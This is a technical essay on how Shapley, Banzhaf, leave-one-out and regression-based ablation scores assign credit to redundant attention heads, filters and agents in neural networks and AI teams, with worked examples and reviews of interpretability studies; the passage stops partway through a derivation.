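Whether splitting a function among several components raises the function's total credit depends on how those components interact with the others. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies this question in markets for model training data, where a seller might copy a dataset and offer it under two names. It proves that copying never lowers the seller's total Shapley payment if returns diminish, meaning that no one's marginal contribution rises as a coalition grows.

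In one of their examples, a player adds 3 to an empty coalition, 2 on average if one of two other players has already joined, and 1 if both have. These positions are equally likely, so the player's Shapley value is $(3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2$. After copying itself, the player gets 7/3 in total. Only the first copy to arrive contributes anything, and the first of two copies tends to arrive earlier than a single player would. The chances that it finds zero, one or two other players present are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6:

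$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{7}{3}$$

Among substitutes, a component gets more credit when it arrives earlier, because its contribution shrinks as others join. However, a component in a network may be useful only when other components already work, in which case it gets less credit for arriving earlier. GPT-2 small's name movers, for instance, rely on heads in earlier layers to steer their attention to the right name.

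### Duplicates that depend on essential components

To see how large this effect can be, take $m$ essential components and two duplicates, A and A′. Performance is 1 if every essential component and at least one duplicate work, and 0 otherwise. A contributes only if all the essential components return before it and A′ returns after it, so A must come second to last and A′ last. There are $(m+2)(m+1)$ equally likely ways to fill the last two places, and only one of them meets this condition:

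$$\phi_A = \phi_{A'} = \frac{1}{(m+1)(m+2)}$$

All the Shapley values sum to 1, and the essential components split what remains equally:

$$\phi_E = \frac{1}{m}\left[1 - \frac{2}{(m+1)(m+2)}\right] = \frac{m+3}{(m+1)(m+2)}$$

Each duplicate therefore gets $1/(m+3)$ of an essential component's share.

| Essential components ($m$) | Each duplicate | Both duplicates | Each essential component |
|---|---|---|---|
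| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| 10 | 1/132 ≈ 0.008 | 1/66 ≈ 0.015 | 13/132 ≈ 0.098 |

Game theorists call the case $m = 1$ the glove game. Two people each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and only a pair is worth anything. The Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. This division makes some sense for people who bargain, because the owner of the left glove can make the other two compete. The formula gives components of a network the same shares, even though they don't bargain.

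Adding a duplicate also reduces the total credit for the function it duplicates. In a network with only A and one essential component, E, both are necessary and each gets 1/2. When A′ is added, the two copies get 1/3 between them and E gets 2/3, so the function's total credit falls by a third. The network still needs that function as much as before, since performance is 0 if both copies are removed. The only change is that the network can now lose one copy without failing.

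This doesn't contradict the theorem of Han and colleagues, because returns don't diminish in this game: A adds nothing to an empty coalition and 1 to a coalition containing only E. Their formula for the change in total credit still applies and gives −1/6, matching the fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Duplication removes a larger share of the credit when there are more essential components. With ten, a single component performing the function gets 1/11, while two duplicates get 1/66 between them, a sixth as much.

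More copies lower the total further. With $k$ duplicates, the function's total credit is

$$\frac{m!\,k!}{(m+k)!}$$

With one essential component and ten duplicates, the duplicates receive 1/11 of the credit in total, or 1/110 each. As the number of copies grows, one of them becomes almost certain to be restored before any other component. The group's total credit therefore approaches the add-one-in score of a single copy, which is 1 if a copy works on its own and 0 if it needs another component.

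A primary and a dormant backup similarly lose credit as essential components are added. With $b = 0.9$ and no essential components, the primary gets 0.55 and the backup gets 0.45. If both need one essential component, the primary gets 0.20, the backup gets 0.15 and the essential component gets 0.65. With ten essential components, the primary gets 0.016, the backup gets 0.007 and each essential component gets 0.098.

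The calculation for GPT-2 small avoided this problem by keeping the other 133 heads working throughout. If all 144 heads were players, as in Held and Yang's game, many orders would restore name movers before the heads that guide them. The name movers and their backups could then receive much less credit than the two-group figures suggest. The reduction would depend on how strictly they need those earlier heads, since GPT-2 small's components don't divide cleanly into essential ones and duplicates.

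Equal sharing among substitutes therefore doesn't guarantee any of them a large share. In the network with ten essential components and two duplicates, a researcher who keeps the ten components with the highest Shapley values will discard both duplicates, and performance will fall from 1 to 0. The duplicates score low because they can contribute only when every essential component has been added before them, which happens in few of the possible orders. Weighting the coalitions differently would give them different shares.

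## How the choice of coalitions changes the shares

Leave-one-out (LOO), add-one-in and Shapley scores average the same marginal contributions but weight coalition sizes differently. LOO uses only the largest coalition, add-one-in uses only the empty one, and Shapley weights all sizes equally. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) uses the term semivalue for any such average in which coalitions of equal size have equal probability.

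The best-known semivalue after Shapley's is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 to measure voting power. It treats all coalitions as equally likely:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Most coalitions are medium-sized, so the Banzhaf value mainly measures what a component adds when about half of the others work. In a model with 144 heads, about 95% of the coalitions that a head can join contain between 60 and 83 other heads. The Shapley value gives those 24 sizes only a sixth of the total weight.

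All four scores can be read off one curve. Suppose that every component other than $i$ works with probability $p$, independently of the rest, and let $g_i(p)$ be the average marginal contribution of $i$ under those conditions. Then $g_i(1)$ is the LOO score, $g_i(0)$ is the add-one-in score and $g_i(1/2)$ is the Banzhaf value. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that the Shapley value is the average height of the curve:

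$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 g_i(p)\,dp$$

For $k$ perfect duplicates that need nothing else, a copy contributes only when the other $k-1$ are all missing, so $g(p) = (1-p)^{k-1}$.

| Score of each copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/512 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Add-one-in | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each copy's Banzhaf value halves with every extra copy. Ten copies together receive about 0.02 for a function worth 1, which is possible because Banzhaf values don't have to sum to the network's performance. With only two players, Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical, so the figures of 0.64 and 0.66 for GPT-2 small's name movers and backups are also Banzhaf values.

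### Duplicates that need essential components

The two scores behave differently when a pair of duplicates, A and A′, can work only if $m$ essential components also work. A contributes if all the essential components are present and A′ is missing. An essential component E contributes if the other $m-1$ are present along with at least one duplicate. Therefore

$$g_A(p) = p^m(1-p), \qquad g_E(p) = p^{m-1}\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr] = p^m(2-p)$$

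and A's score is $(1-p)/(2-p)$ of E's. At $p = 1/2$ this is 1/3, so a duplicate gets a third of an essential component's Banzhaf value however many essential components there are. Its Shapley value, by contrast, is $1/(m+3)$ of theirs.

The difference comes from the factor $p^m$. When $m$ is large, both curves are close to zero except where $p$ is near 1, so the Shapley average depends almost entirely on coalitions that contain nearly every component. A′ is nearly always present in those coalitions, so A is rarely needed. The Banzhaf value fixes $p$ at 1/2, where A′ is missing half the time.

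This steady ratio is of limited use because the Banzhaf values themselves can be very small. With ten essential components, a duplicate's Banzhaf value is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, compared with a Shapley value of 1/132, or about 0.008. An independent component that adds 0.005 to every coalition scores 0.005 on both measures, so it ranks below the duplicates by Shapley value and above them by Banzhaf value.

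### Permutation sampling

Ghorbani and Zou estimate Shapley values with permutation sampling, which works through one random order of the components at a time:

1. Measure the intact network.
2. Put the components in a random order.
3. Ablate them one at a time in that order, without restoring any, and measure performance after each ablation.
4. Credit each component with the drop in performance at its own ablation.
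5. Repeat with new random orders and average each component's drops.

Removing components in one order gives the same contributions as restoring them in the reverse order, so the averages approach the Shapley values as the number of orders grows. After the first measurement, one full order takes 144 more for a model with 144 heads and 17,216 more for Inception-v3, the image classifier in Ghorbani and Zou's main experiments.

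Rare contributions are hard to estimate by sampling orders. With ten essential components, each duplicate contributes in only one of every 132 orders. After 100 sampled orders, there is a 47% chance that a given duplicate has never contributed and a 22% chance that neither has. A duplicate that has never contributed gets an estimated Shapley value of 0, the same as its LOO score.

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of measurements with a multi-armed bandit method (a way of choosing among options with unknown payoffs). They want to find the top 100 filters, so they keep sampling a filter only while its confidence interval includes the 100th-largest value. Held and Yang want to find harmful heads, so they stop sampling a head once they are confident whether its value is positive or negative. This leaves the sizes of the clearly positive values less certain, and those sizes determine how a backup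 ranks against other useful heads.

### Stopping each order early

Both pairs of researchers also cut each order short, which is called truncation. Ghorbani and Zou stop measuring once performance falls below a threshold, reasoning that removing more filters from a network that has already failed changes little. They list thresholds of 20% accuracy for Inception-v3 and 60% for SqueezeNet, a smaller network that they trained to detect gender in photographs. Another passage in the paper gives 10%. A model that always guessed the more common gender would score about 60% on the SqueezeNet data.

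The algorithm records a contribution of zero for every filter it skips. The recorded drops in one order therefore sum to the intact performance minus the performance at the stopping point. For Inception-v3, which scored 74% in the tests, up to 20 points can go uncredited. This error is modest and shrinks as the threshold approaches the performance of a network with everything removed.

Held and Yang skip the rest of an order once fewer than half the heads remain, whatever the model's performance at that point. This means they don't have to choose a threshold for each dataset, but they state that it biases the estimates towards what heads do when most of the network is present. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same rule for two other models with 144 heads.

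The rule penalizes duplicates. Let $u$ be the fraction of heads already ablated when a particular head's turn comes. In a random order, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and each other head has already gone with probability $u$. One of $k$ duplicates causes a drop only if the other $k-1$ have gone, which has probability $u^{k-1}$. Averaged over a full order, this gives the usual share of $1/k$. If measurement stops at the halfway point, the average becomes

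$$\int_0^{1/2} u^{k-1}\,du = \frac{(1/2)^k}{k}$$

An independent head with the same effect contributes whenever its turn comes, so its average falls only from 1 to 1/2. Relative to that head, each duplicate now gets

$$\frac{(1/2)^k/k}{1/2} = \frac{(1/2)^{k-1}}{k}$$

| Number of duplicates | Full orders | Half-network rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/32 |

These averages count the skipped contributions as zeros. Held and Yang's description of the rule is also consistent with dropping them and averaging only the measured contributions. That would double both the duplicate's score and the independent head's score, so their ratio would stay the same. The calculation assumes a large number of heads, but for 144 heads and two duplicates the exact ratio is within 0.002 of 1/4.

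Held and Yang mainly wanted to remove heads with negative values, so shrinking a head's share doesn't matter for that purpose if the share stays positive. But the rule can change the sign if a head does harm while its primary is present. Suppose a backup lowers performance by 0.1 when the primary is present and raises it by 0.2 when the primary is absent. Over full orders, the primary is absent half the time, and the backup's Shapley value is $-0.05 + 0.10 = 0.05$. Over the first half of each order, the primary is absent only a quarter of the time, and the backup's average measured contribution is $-0.075 + 0.05 = -0.025$. Held and Yang's method would remove this head, which is reasonable for someone who will keep the primary but bad for someone who plans to prune much further.

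In an earlier version of the paper, Held and Yang pruned further, and their estimates worked better than plain permutation sampling. Accuracy was 1.6 points higher on average over all pruning levels and 15.1 points higher with 44% of the heads left. The two estimators differ in truncation and in how they allocate samples, so the gain could come from less noisy estimates rather than from the focus on large coalitions.

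### Networks that fail after a few removals

Duplicates can lose credit even without truncation. If a network stops working long before half of its components are removed, the components removed after that point contribute nothing, and the exact Shapley value has much the same bias as the half-network rule. For example, in the game with ten essential components, the half-network rule would lower a duplicate's score by only 0.3%, because an essential component has nearly always been removed before the halfway point.

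Suppose more generally that performance collapses once a fraction $q$ of the components has gone, whichever ones they are. A component with no duplicate contributes if its turn comes before the collapse, which has probability $q$. One of two duplicates contributes only if its turn comes before the collapse and its twin has already gone:

$$\int_0^q u\,du = \frac{q^2}{2}$$

Its share relative to the unduplicated component is therefore $q/2$. For $k$ duplicates the share is $q^{k-1}/k$, the same formula as under the half-network rule with $q$ in place of 1/2. Each component also gets an equal part of the credit for the collapse, because removing any of them may trigger it. This raises every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

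If $q = 0.1$, a duplicate gets 0.005 and an unduplicated component with the same effect gets 0.1, twenty times as much. With three duplicates instead of two, the factor is 300. If removing both members of a pair early on would lower the network's performance by 0.2, each member would still rank below every unduplicated component with an effect greater than 0.01.

A value of 0.1 is realistic for at least one large network. When Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in 100 random orders, Inception-v3 failed after losing about 10% of its filters and SqueezeNet after losing about 20%. These thresholds would give duplicates 1/20 and 1/10 of an unduplicated filter's credit, respectively. Real networks get worse before they fail completely. If a filter's effect shrinks as performance declines, duplicates' shares would be even smaller, because duplicates contribute later in the removal order than other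 filters do.

Attention heads may tolerate more random removal. In Held and Yang's tests on French, removing five of 144 heads at random lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 73.0% on a task with three possible answers. Removing 3.5% of the heads therefore lost about a tenth of the model's margin over guessing. But some language models depend on single heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found two such heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, both in the second layer. Ablating either one reduces the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 78.5% to about 1%. On this task, these heads are close to the essential components of the earlier examples. If heads are removed in a random order, at least one of the two will, more often than not, be among the first third removed.

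### Regression on random ablations

Bair and colleagues ablate a random set of heads, measure accuracy, restore the heads and repeat with another set, which avoids long sequences of removals. They then fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from which heads were missing, and consider the heads with the most negative coefficients most important. *Explaining by Removing* lists additive models like this one, Shapley values and single removals as different ways to summarize the same ablations.

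The coefficients estimate a Banzhaf-type score. If each head is present independently of the others, the masks with head $i$ and the masks without it contain the same mix of other heads on average. The difference in mean performance between the two groups is then the average marginal contribution of $i$, which is also its coefficient in the best linear fit. Marichal and Mathonet prove this for any probability $p$ that a player is present, and call the coefficients weighted Banzhaf values. These are $g_i(p)$ in the notation above, and $p = 1/2$ gives the ordinary Banzhaf value.

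A researcher who ablates a share $a$ of the heads in each mask therefore measures $g_i(1-a)$. For one of $k$ perfect duplicates this equals $a^{k-1}$, relative to an independent head with the same effect:

| Share of heads ablated | Each of 2 copies | Each of 3 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Bair's team ablated between 1% and 5% of the heads, depending on the model and task. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with about 5%. At these settings, duplicates score close to their LOO scores of zero, and partial substitutes also score close to their LOO scores. If GPT-2 small's name movers and backups were two players in such a regression, the name movers' coefficient would be $0.28 + 0.72a$, where $a$ is the fraction ablated. That is 0.32 at 5%, close to the LOO score of 0.28, and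 0.64 at 50%.

The small number of masks makes duplicates even harder to find. For mathematics problems on Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks, each ablating 2% of the heads. Each head is therefore ablated in about two masks, and only about one pair of heads in 25 is ablated together in any mask. For the remaining pairs, the data contain no measurement of the effect of ablating both heads. Chen's team used 200 masks for 1,152 heads, and each pair was ablated together in half a mask on average. Both teams also fitted the model with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero.

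Bair and colleagues openly accept this limitation. Their method assumes that the effects of the heads they are looking for roughly add up, and it treats interactions as noise. They ablate only a small share of heads at a time because removing more damages the whole model and hides what individual heads do. For example, Llama-3.1-8B needs two particular heads for mathematics, and if either is missing, accuracy is close to zero regardless of the other heads. Both are present in 96% of masks when 2% of heads are removed at random, but in only a quarter of masks when half are removed.

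A researcher can avoid this problem and still ablate a large share of the players by choosing fewer players. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits a lasso regression, as a comparison for its own method, to 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of the same Llama model. Each subset leaves out about half of the 96, which is less than 5% of the model's heads, and everything outside the three layers stays intact. Two duplicates within those layers would each get about half of an independent head's score, as in the ordinary Banzhaf value. If one duplicate were outside those layers, it would never be ablated, and the one inside would get zero.

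## How the rankings differ in experiments

A researcher who wants to study or delete the most important components needs only their ranking. Several experiments compare the ranking from leave-one-out (LOO) scores with rankings from scores averaged over many coalitions. Some of these averaged scores are Shapley values, and others come from regression on random ablations or from a learned search over sets of components.

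### Removing the top components or keeping them

Most of these experiments test a ranking either by removing the top $k$ components and measuring the loss, or by keeping only the top $k$ and measuring the remaining performance. The two tests can favor different rankings, even in a small network.

Suppose A and A′ are perfect duplicates, either of which alone supplies the same 0.6 of the performance, while C adds 0.25 and D adds 0.15 whichever other components are present. The LOO scores are 0 for A and A′, 0.25 for C and 0.15 for D, so LOO ranks C first, then D, then the duplicates. The Shapley values are 0.30 for each duplicate, 0.25 for C and 0.15 for D, so the duplicates come first.

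| $k$ | Loss after removing top $k$: LOO | Loss after removing top $k$: Shapley | Performance keeping top $k$: LOO | Performance keeping top $k$: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

When only one component is removed, no ranking can do better than LOO, because LOO's top component is by definition the one whose removal hurts performance the most. With two or three removals, Shapley does better because it ranks both duplicates near the top, so both are removed. When the top $k$ components are kept instead, Shapley does better until $k = 3$, where one of its three components is a second copy that adds nothing.

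No ranking does best on the removal test at every $k$ here, because the most damaging single removal is C but the most damaging pair is A and A′. Which ranking does best in a study therefore depends partly on which value of $k$ it reports, or on whether it averages over many.

Some studies also count how many documented backups rank near the top. LOO is at a disadvantage on that test because a perfect substitute has a LOO score of zero.

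### Class-specific filters in Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou used a removal test to compare Shapley and LOO rankings. They looked for filters in Inception-v3 that matter for recognizing one class of image, and measured performance as the share of that class's images that the network labeled correctly. After estimating the Shapley values, they set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to the network's overall accuracy, so that the remaining top filters would be specific to the class.

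The experiment covered four classes: carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. Removing the top 40 filters by Shapley value sharply reduced recognition of the class and left overall accuracy intact. Removing filters in order of LOO score, weight size or response size was less effective. For carousels, removing ten filters by Shapley value cut accuracy to 20%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based score, accuracy was 64% after ten removals and 40% after twenty.

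This is direct evidence that the two rankings differ, but it comes from few images. Ghorbani and Zou computed the scores on 25 images per class and tested them on another 25, so the fall to 8% means the network still recognized two of the 25 carousel images.

The small sample also puts LOO at a disadvantage unrelated to redundancy. If the LOO scores came from the same 25 images, each could only be a multiple of 4 percentage points. Most of the 17,216 filters would probably tie at zero, and a filter whose removal caused a single borderline image to be misclassified would rank above them all. A Shapley estimate averages accuracy drops over many random orders, so it can distinguish filters that tie under LOO.

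Pairs of duplicates also probably don't explain Shapley's lead. Inception-v3 fails so early when filters are removed at random that each of two duplicates gets only about a twentieth of the credit an unduplicated filter gets. Shapley's advantage may instead come from finer measurement, or from weaker interactions spread over many filters.

### A network trained to be more redundant

Ghorbani and Zou also tested how redundancy changes Shapley values. They trained a second copy of their gender-detection network, SqueezeNet, using dropout that switched off each filter with probability 0.5. The new network was 95.0% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the original.

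The network trained with dropout had Shapley values more concentrated around zero, and it withstood the removal of its top filters better. It also kept working after losing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked. But removing the top 30 of its 2,976 filters still destroyed its performance, so dropout had not made every filter replaceable.

Large positive and large negative Shapley values became rarer in the new network, but the average value barely changed. Shapley values have a fixed sum, which is about 38 points of accuracy in the original network and 35 in the new one when measurement stops at 60% accuracy. The average filter gets about 0.013 points in the original network and 0.012 in the new one.

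Dropout spreads the credit more evenly across filters in this experiment. Redundancy would have this effect, since duplicates share credit, but so would a network in which each filter did a small separate job. LOO scores could help tell these explanations apart, because they would sum to about the same total as the Shapley values if the jobs were separate and to much less if the filters were substitutes. The experiment reports only Shapley values for the two networks, so it doesn't establish why the credit is more even.

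### Predicting the effect of many removals

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested how well component scores predict the damage from removing a random set of components, rather than the top-ranked ones. For each set, they added up the scores of its members and compared the total with the measured change in the network's output. The output was the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class.

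Their own scores come from linear regression on random ablations. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they ablated a random 5% of the filters in each of 100,000 trials. On new random sets of the same size, the regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs. LOO was the best of the four alternatives, with 0.34. The regression scores account for roughly 42% of the variation between sets and the LOO scores for roughly 12%, estimated by squaring the correlations.

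Given enough data, regression was bound to score best at that size, because least squares finds the scores whose sums best match the measured outputs, and the test measures that match. The size of the gap and the results when tests remove more components than training did are more informative. Regression scored best at every share of removed components that Shah and colleagues tried. On a smaller network, where training removed 10% of the filters, its correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.70 when tests removed 12.5%, and to 0.68 when they removed 15%.

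The number of measurements doesn't seem to explain the gap. LOO needs one ablation per filter, or 22,720, while the regression used 100,000. But Shah and colleagues report that regression still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer samples, and a fifth of 100,000 is 20,000, slightly fewer than LOO needs.

It may seem odd that ablating only 5% of the filters makes so much difference, since duplicates score close to zero at that share. The reason could be that 5% of ResNet-50 is 1,136 filters, enough for many weak interactions to add up. Let $e_{ij}$ be the damage from removing $i$ and $j$ together minus the sum of their separate damages, which is positive for substitutes. If components interact only in pairs, the regression score at ablation share $a$ is

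$$g_i(1-a) = \text{LOO}_i + a \sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}$$

A filter with a leave-one-out score of 0.05 might overlap with 1,000 others by 0.001 each. Each overlap would be too small to notice, but together they would add $0.05 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 0.05$ and double the filter's score.

The same formula also applies to interactions that aren't redundancy in any useful sense. Shah and colleagues set the removed filters' weights to zero, which they note pushes the network's activations away from their usual range. A filter may become more or less important simply because the network around it is damaged. Their result shows that removing filters one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing a thousand, but it doesn't show that particular filters stand in for one another.

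### Attention heads that carry image information

In models that answer questions about images, removing one attention head often has little effect. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten such models to name the main object in a photograph. They used 200 photographs that the model had labeled correctly. To ablate a head, they replaced the image information available to it with an average over 100 other images, then measured the change in the score for the right word.

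In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score in 80% of cases. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ablating one head at a time is unreliable, because other heads could compensate. But 5% is about fifty times an equal share among the model's 1,024 heads. If a hundred heads each contributed 1% independently, none would pass 5%, and leave-one-out ablation would still rank them correctly.

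Their comparison of rankings is better evidence. For each photograph, they ablated a random 75% of the heads 10,000 times and fitted a linear model to the results. They then compared its ranking with a LOO ranking on two tests:

- Starting with every head ablated, how many heads must they restore, from the top of the ranking, to recover more than 80% of the score?
- Starting with the intact model, how many must they remove to bring the score below 20%?

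The regression ranking needed fewer heads than LOO on both tests in all ten models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this also held at other thresholds, from 50% to 90% of the score recovered or removed.

The restoring test suits a regression that removes 75% of the heads, because both measure heads while most others are missing. The removal test starts from the intact model, as LOO does, so regression's lead there is stronger evidence in its favor. Sampling noise in the LOO scores can't explain that lead, because removing a given head for a given photograph always produces the same change.

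Kim and colleagues also varied the share of heads removed during scoring, from 12.5% to 87.5%. Shares above 50% gave rankings that needed fewer heads, and the results differed little among those shares. The duplicate calculations would predict this if many heads overlap. When 75% of heads are removed, each of two perfect duplicates gets 0.75 times an independent head's score, and each of three gets 0.56 times. At 12.5%, these fractions fall to 0.125 and 0.016.

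Kim's team could ablate a far larger share of heads than Bair and colleagues could, probably because its ablation is narrower. Each ablated head loses access to the image but still processes the text, so the model can still work as a language model with three-quarters of its heads ablated.

Comparing the two tests also provides a check for redundancy. If the heads' contributions added up, any set that recovered 80% of the score when restored would leave 20% when removed, so both tests would need the same number of heads. When heads are substitutes, the removal test needs more, because restoring one of two perfect duplicates recovers their function but eliminating it requires removing both. The restoration test needs more when heads depend on each other, since removing one is enough to eliminate their joint function.

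Kim and colleagues found that the removal test needed significantly more heads, and that the gap widened in larger models. They conclude that the models use redundant heads, which fits this reasoning. The result doesn't show whether those heads respond to a removal or overlapped all along. The evidence also covers only one simple task. The method takes a lot of computation, about 0.81 GPU-hours per photograph.

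### Teams of AI agents

LOO does much better in a study with far fewer players. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the members of AI agent teams, where each agent is a language model with an assigned role and tools. The teams had four to six members and worked on planning, office tasks, web research and programming. With so few players, the researchers could measure every coalition and compute Shapley values exactly.

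In experiments, leave-one-out (LOO) identified bottleneck agents as effectively as methods that use many coalitions, at 2.2 to 11.9 times lower cost. These savings are roughly what we would expect from evaluating fewer coalitions. A team of four has 16 coalitions, of which LOO needs five, and a team of six has 64, of which LOO needs seven.

Lu and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, meaning agents whose removal badly hurts the team. This favors LOO, which measures the harm from removing each agent. They tested rankings by changing the top-ranked agents and measuring the result on 200 new tasks. When only one agent changes, the agent ranked first by LOO is already the one whose removal does the most damage, apart from differences between the tasks used for scoring and for testing.

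Team structure also matters. In two of the four designs, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and assembles the answer. Removing it can stop the whole team, so any reasonable score should rank it high. On the planning task, credit was more concentrated in these two designs than in the two without an orchestrator. *Agent That Matters*, a closely related paper, finds LOO a reliable proxy for Shapley and Banzhaf values but limits this claim to hierarchical systems.

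In another design, the agents work separately and the team returns the first successful answer, so agents that can solve the same tasks are substitutes. Suppose that A and B both solve the same 40% of tasks and C alone solves another 10%. The LOO scores are 0 for A and B and 0.1 for C, while the Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. LOO ranks C first and Shapley ranks it last. C is the only bottleneck, although it solves the fewest tasks.

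*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a milder example of this failure. The reference scores for three roles were 3, 11 and 0, but LOO gave 0, 8 and 0. LOO still ranked the most important role first, but it tied the role with a reference score of 3 with the one that scored 0.

The paper leaves redundant teams out of its standard evaluation, partly because LOO's failures on them would be a poor measure of the task's difficulty. That choice is sensible for the paper's purpose, but good results for LOO on such a benchmark would not hold for redundant teams.

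### Single-head scores and a learned search

In a large comparison on language models, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between LOO and a method designed to handle interactions. It tested rankings of attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks per model, including name completion (IOI).

The JuntaLearner method searches for sets of heads whose joint removal does the most damage. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, learning which heads to include. It removes a head by replacing the head's output with the one it would have on an altered prompt, such as one with a different name.

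Each ranking has three scores. The removal score is the loss from removing the top heads, divided by the loss from replacing every head's output. The keeping score is the share of that full loss recovered when only the top heads are kept. The specificity score is the damage to the task minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task.

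| Ranking | Removal | Keeping | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| LOO, from most helpful to most harmful | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LOO, by size of effect regardless of sign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner leads leave-one-out by 0.01 on removal. Its lead is larger with the best settings, partly because the researchers chose those settings from dozens of configurations for most tasks.

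How a researcher sorts the LOO scores affects the results more than whether the method measures components in sets. Sorting by absolute value worsens the removal result by 0.08, because it puts harmful heads near the top. GPT-2 small's negative name movers are harmful in this sense, and removing them offsets part of the damage from removing useful heads.

The averaging also helps LOO. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of removing the top-ranked heads, from 1 to about 25 at a time, and gave small sets more weight to reward compact circuits. About two-fifths of the weight falls on sets of one to three heads, where LOO is hardest to beat and substitutes are unlikely to be removed together.

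The evidence that searching over sets helps is weaker than the paper suggests. The clearest sign cited in its discussion is that starting with large sets beat training on single heads for all three models on all three measures. But these differences were estimated with a statistical model fitted to the training runs, and none of the nine reached one standard deviation. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, JuntaLearner's default setting beat every alternative on all three measures when the tasks were pooled. It was also faster than LOO on that model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 for LOO, because LOO's running time grows with the number of heads.

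Averages over 15 cases can also hide a clear failure on one group of heads. On the IOI task, replacing the outputs of GPT-2 small's name movers gave a score of 0.14, while replacing those of their backups gave 0.74. Gong and colleagues, who replaced the outputs with zeros, had found losses of 0.28 and 0.30. The choice of replacement can therefore determine whether the two groups rank almost equally or the backups rank far higher. Shapley values would not reverse that order if the two groups were the only players.

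### How the training target and the summary change the winner

Matryoshka Attribution also learns a ranking, but it trains by keeping a set of components and replacing everything else. This matches the keeping test, whereas JuntaLearner's training matches the removal test. Each method won more often on the test that matches its training. Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's default on keeping in eight of the 15 cases, but lost to it on removal in 12 and on specificity in 13. Matryoshka Attribution's lowest keeping score was 0.42, and every other method scored below that on keeping in at least one case.

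Even the keeping test can rank methods differently depending on how researchers summarize its results. A model that keeps only some of its heads can outperform the intact model if the removed heads were harmful. One common summary counts this overshoot as extra success, and another counts it as error. On a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution led on the summary that rewards overshoot. On the summary that penalizes overshoot, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0.

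### How far the rankings themselves overlap

Similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar rankings, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured what share of JuntaLearner's top heads appeared at the top of other rankings. They used the IOI task on GPT-2 small and compared lists of up to 50 of the model's 144 heads. When each removal could freely affect the rest of the model, the LOO ranking agreed with JuntaLearner's more closely than a gradient-based ranking did. The researchers caution that agreement doesn't show that a ranking is accurate, since none of the rankings is known to be correct.

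The paper's appendix also describes a sampling method that is closer to the Shapley value than the paper indicates. It draws random sets of heads, measures the damage from removing each set, and compares sets that contain head $i$ with sets of the same size that don't. It then averages the differences over the sampled sizes.

Let $A_k$ be the average damage from removing sets of size $k$ that contain $i$, and $B_k$ the average for sets of size $k$ that don't. If the method uses every size from 1 to $n-1$, the score is

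$$s_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (A_k - B_k)$$

The Shapley value instead compares each set containing $i$ with the same set without it, which is one smaller:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (A_k - B_{k-1})$$

The two sums contain the same terms except for $A_n$, which is the damage $D$ from removing every head, and $B_0$, which is zero. Therefore

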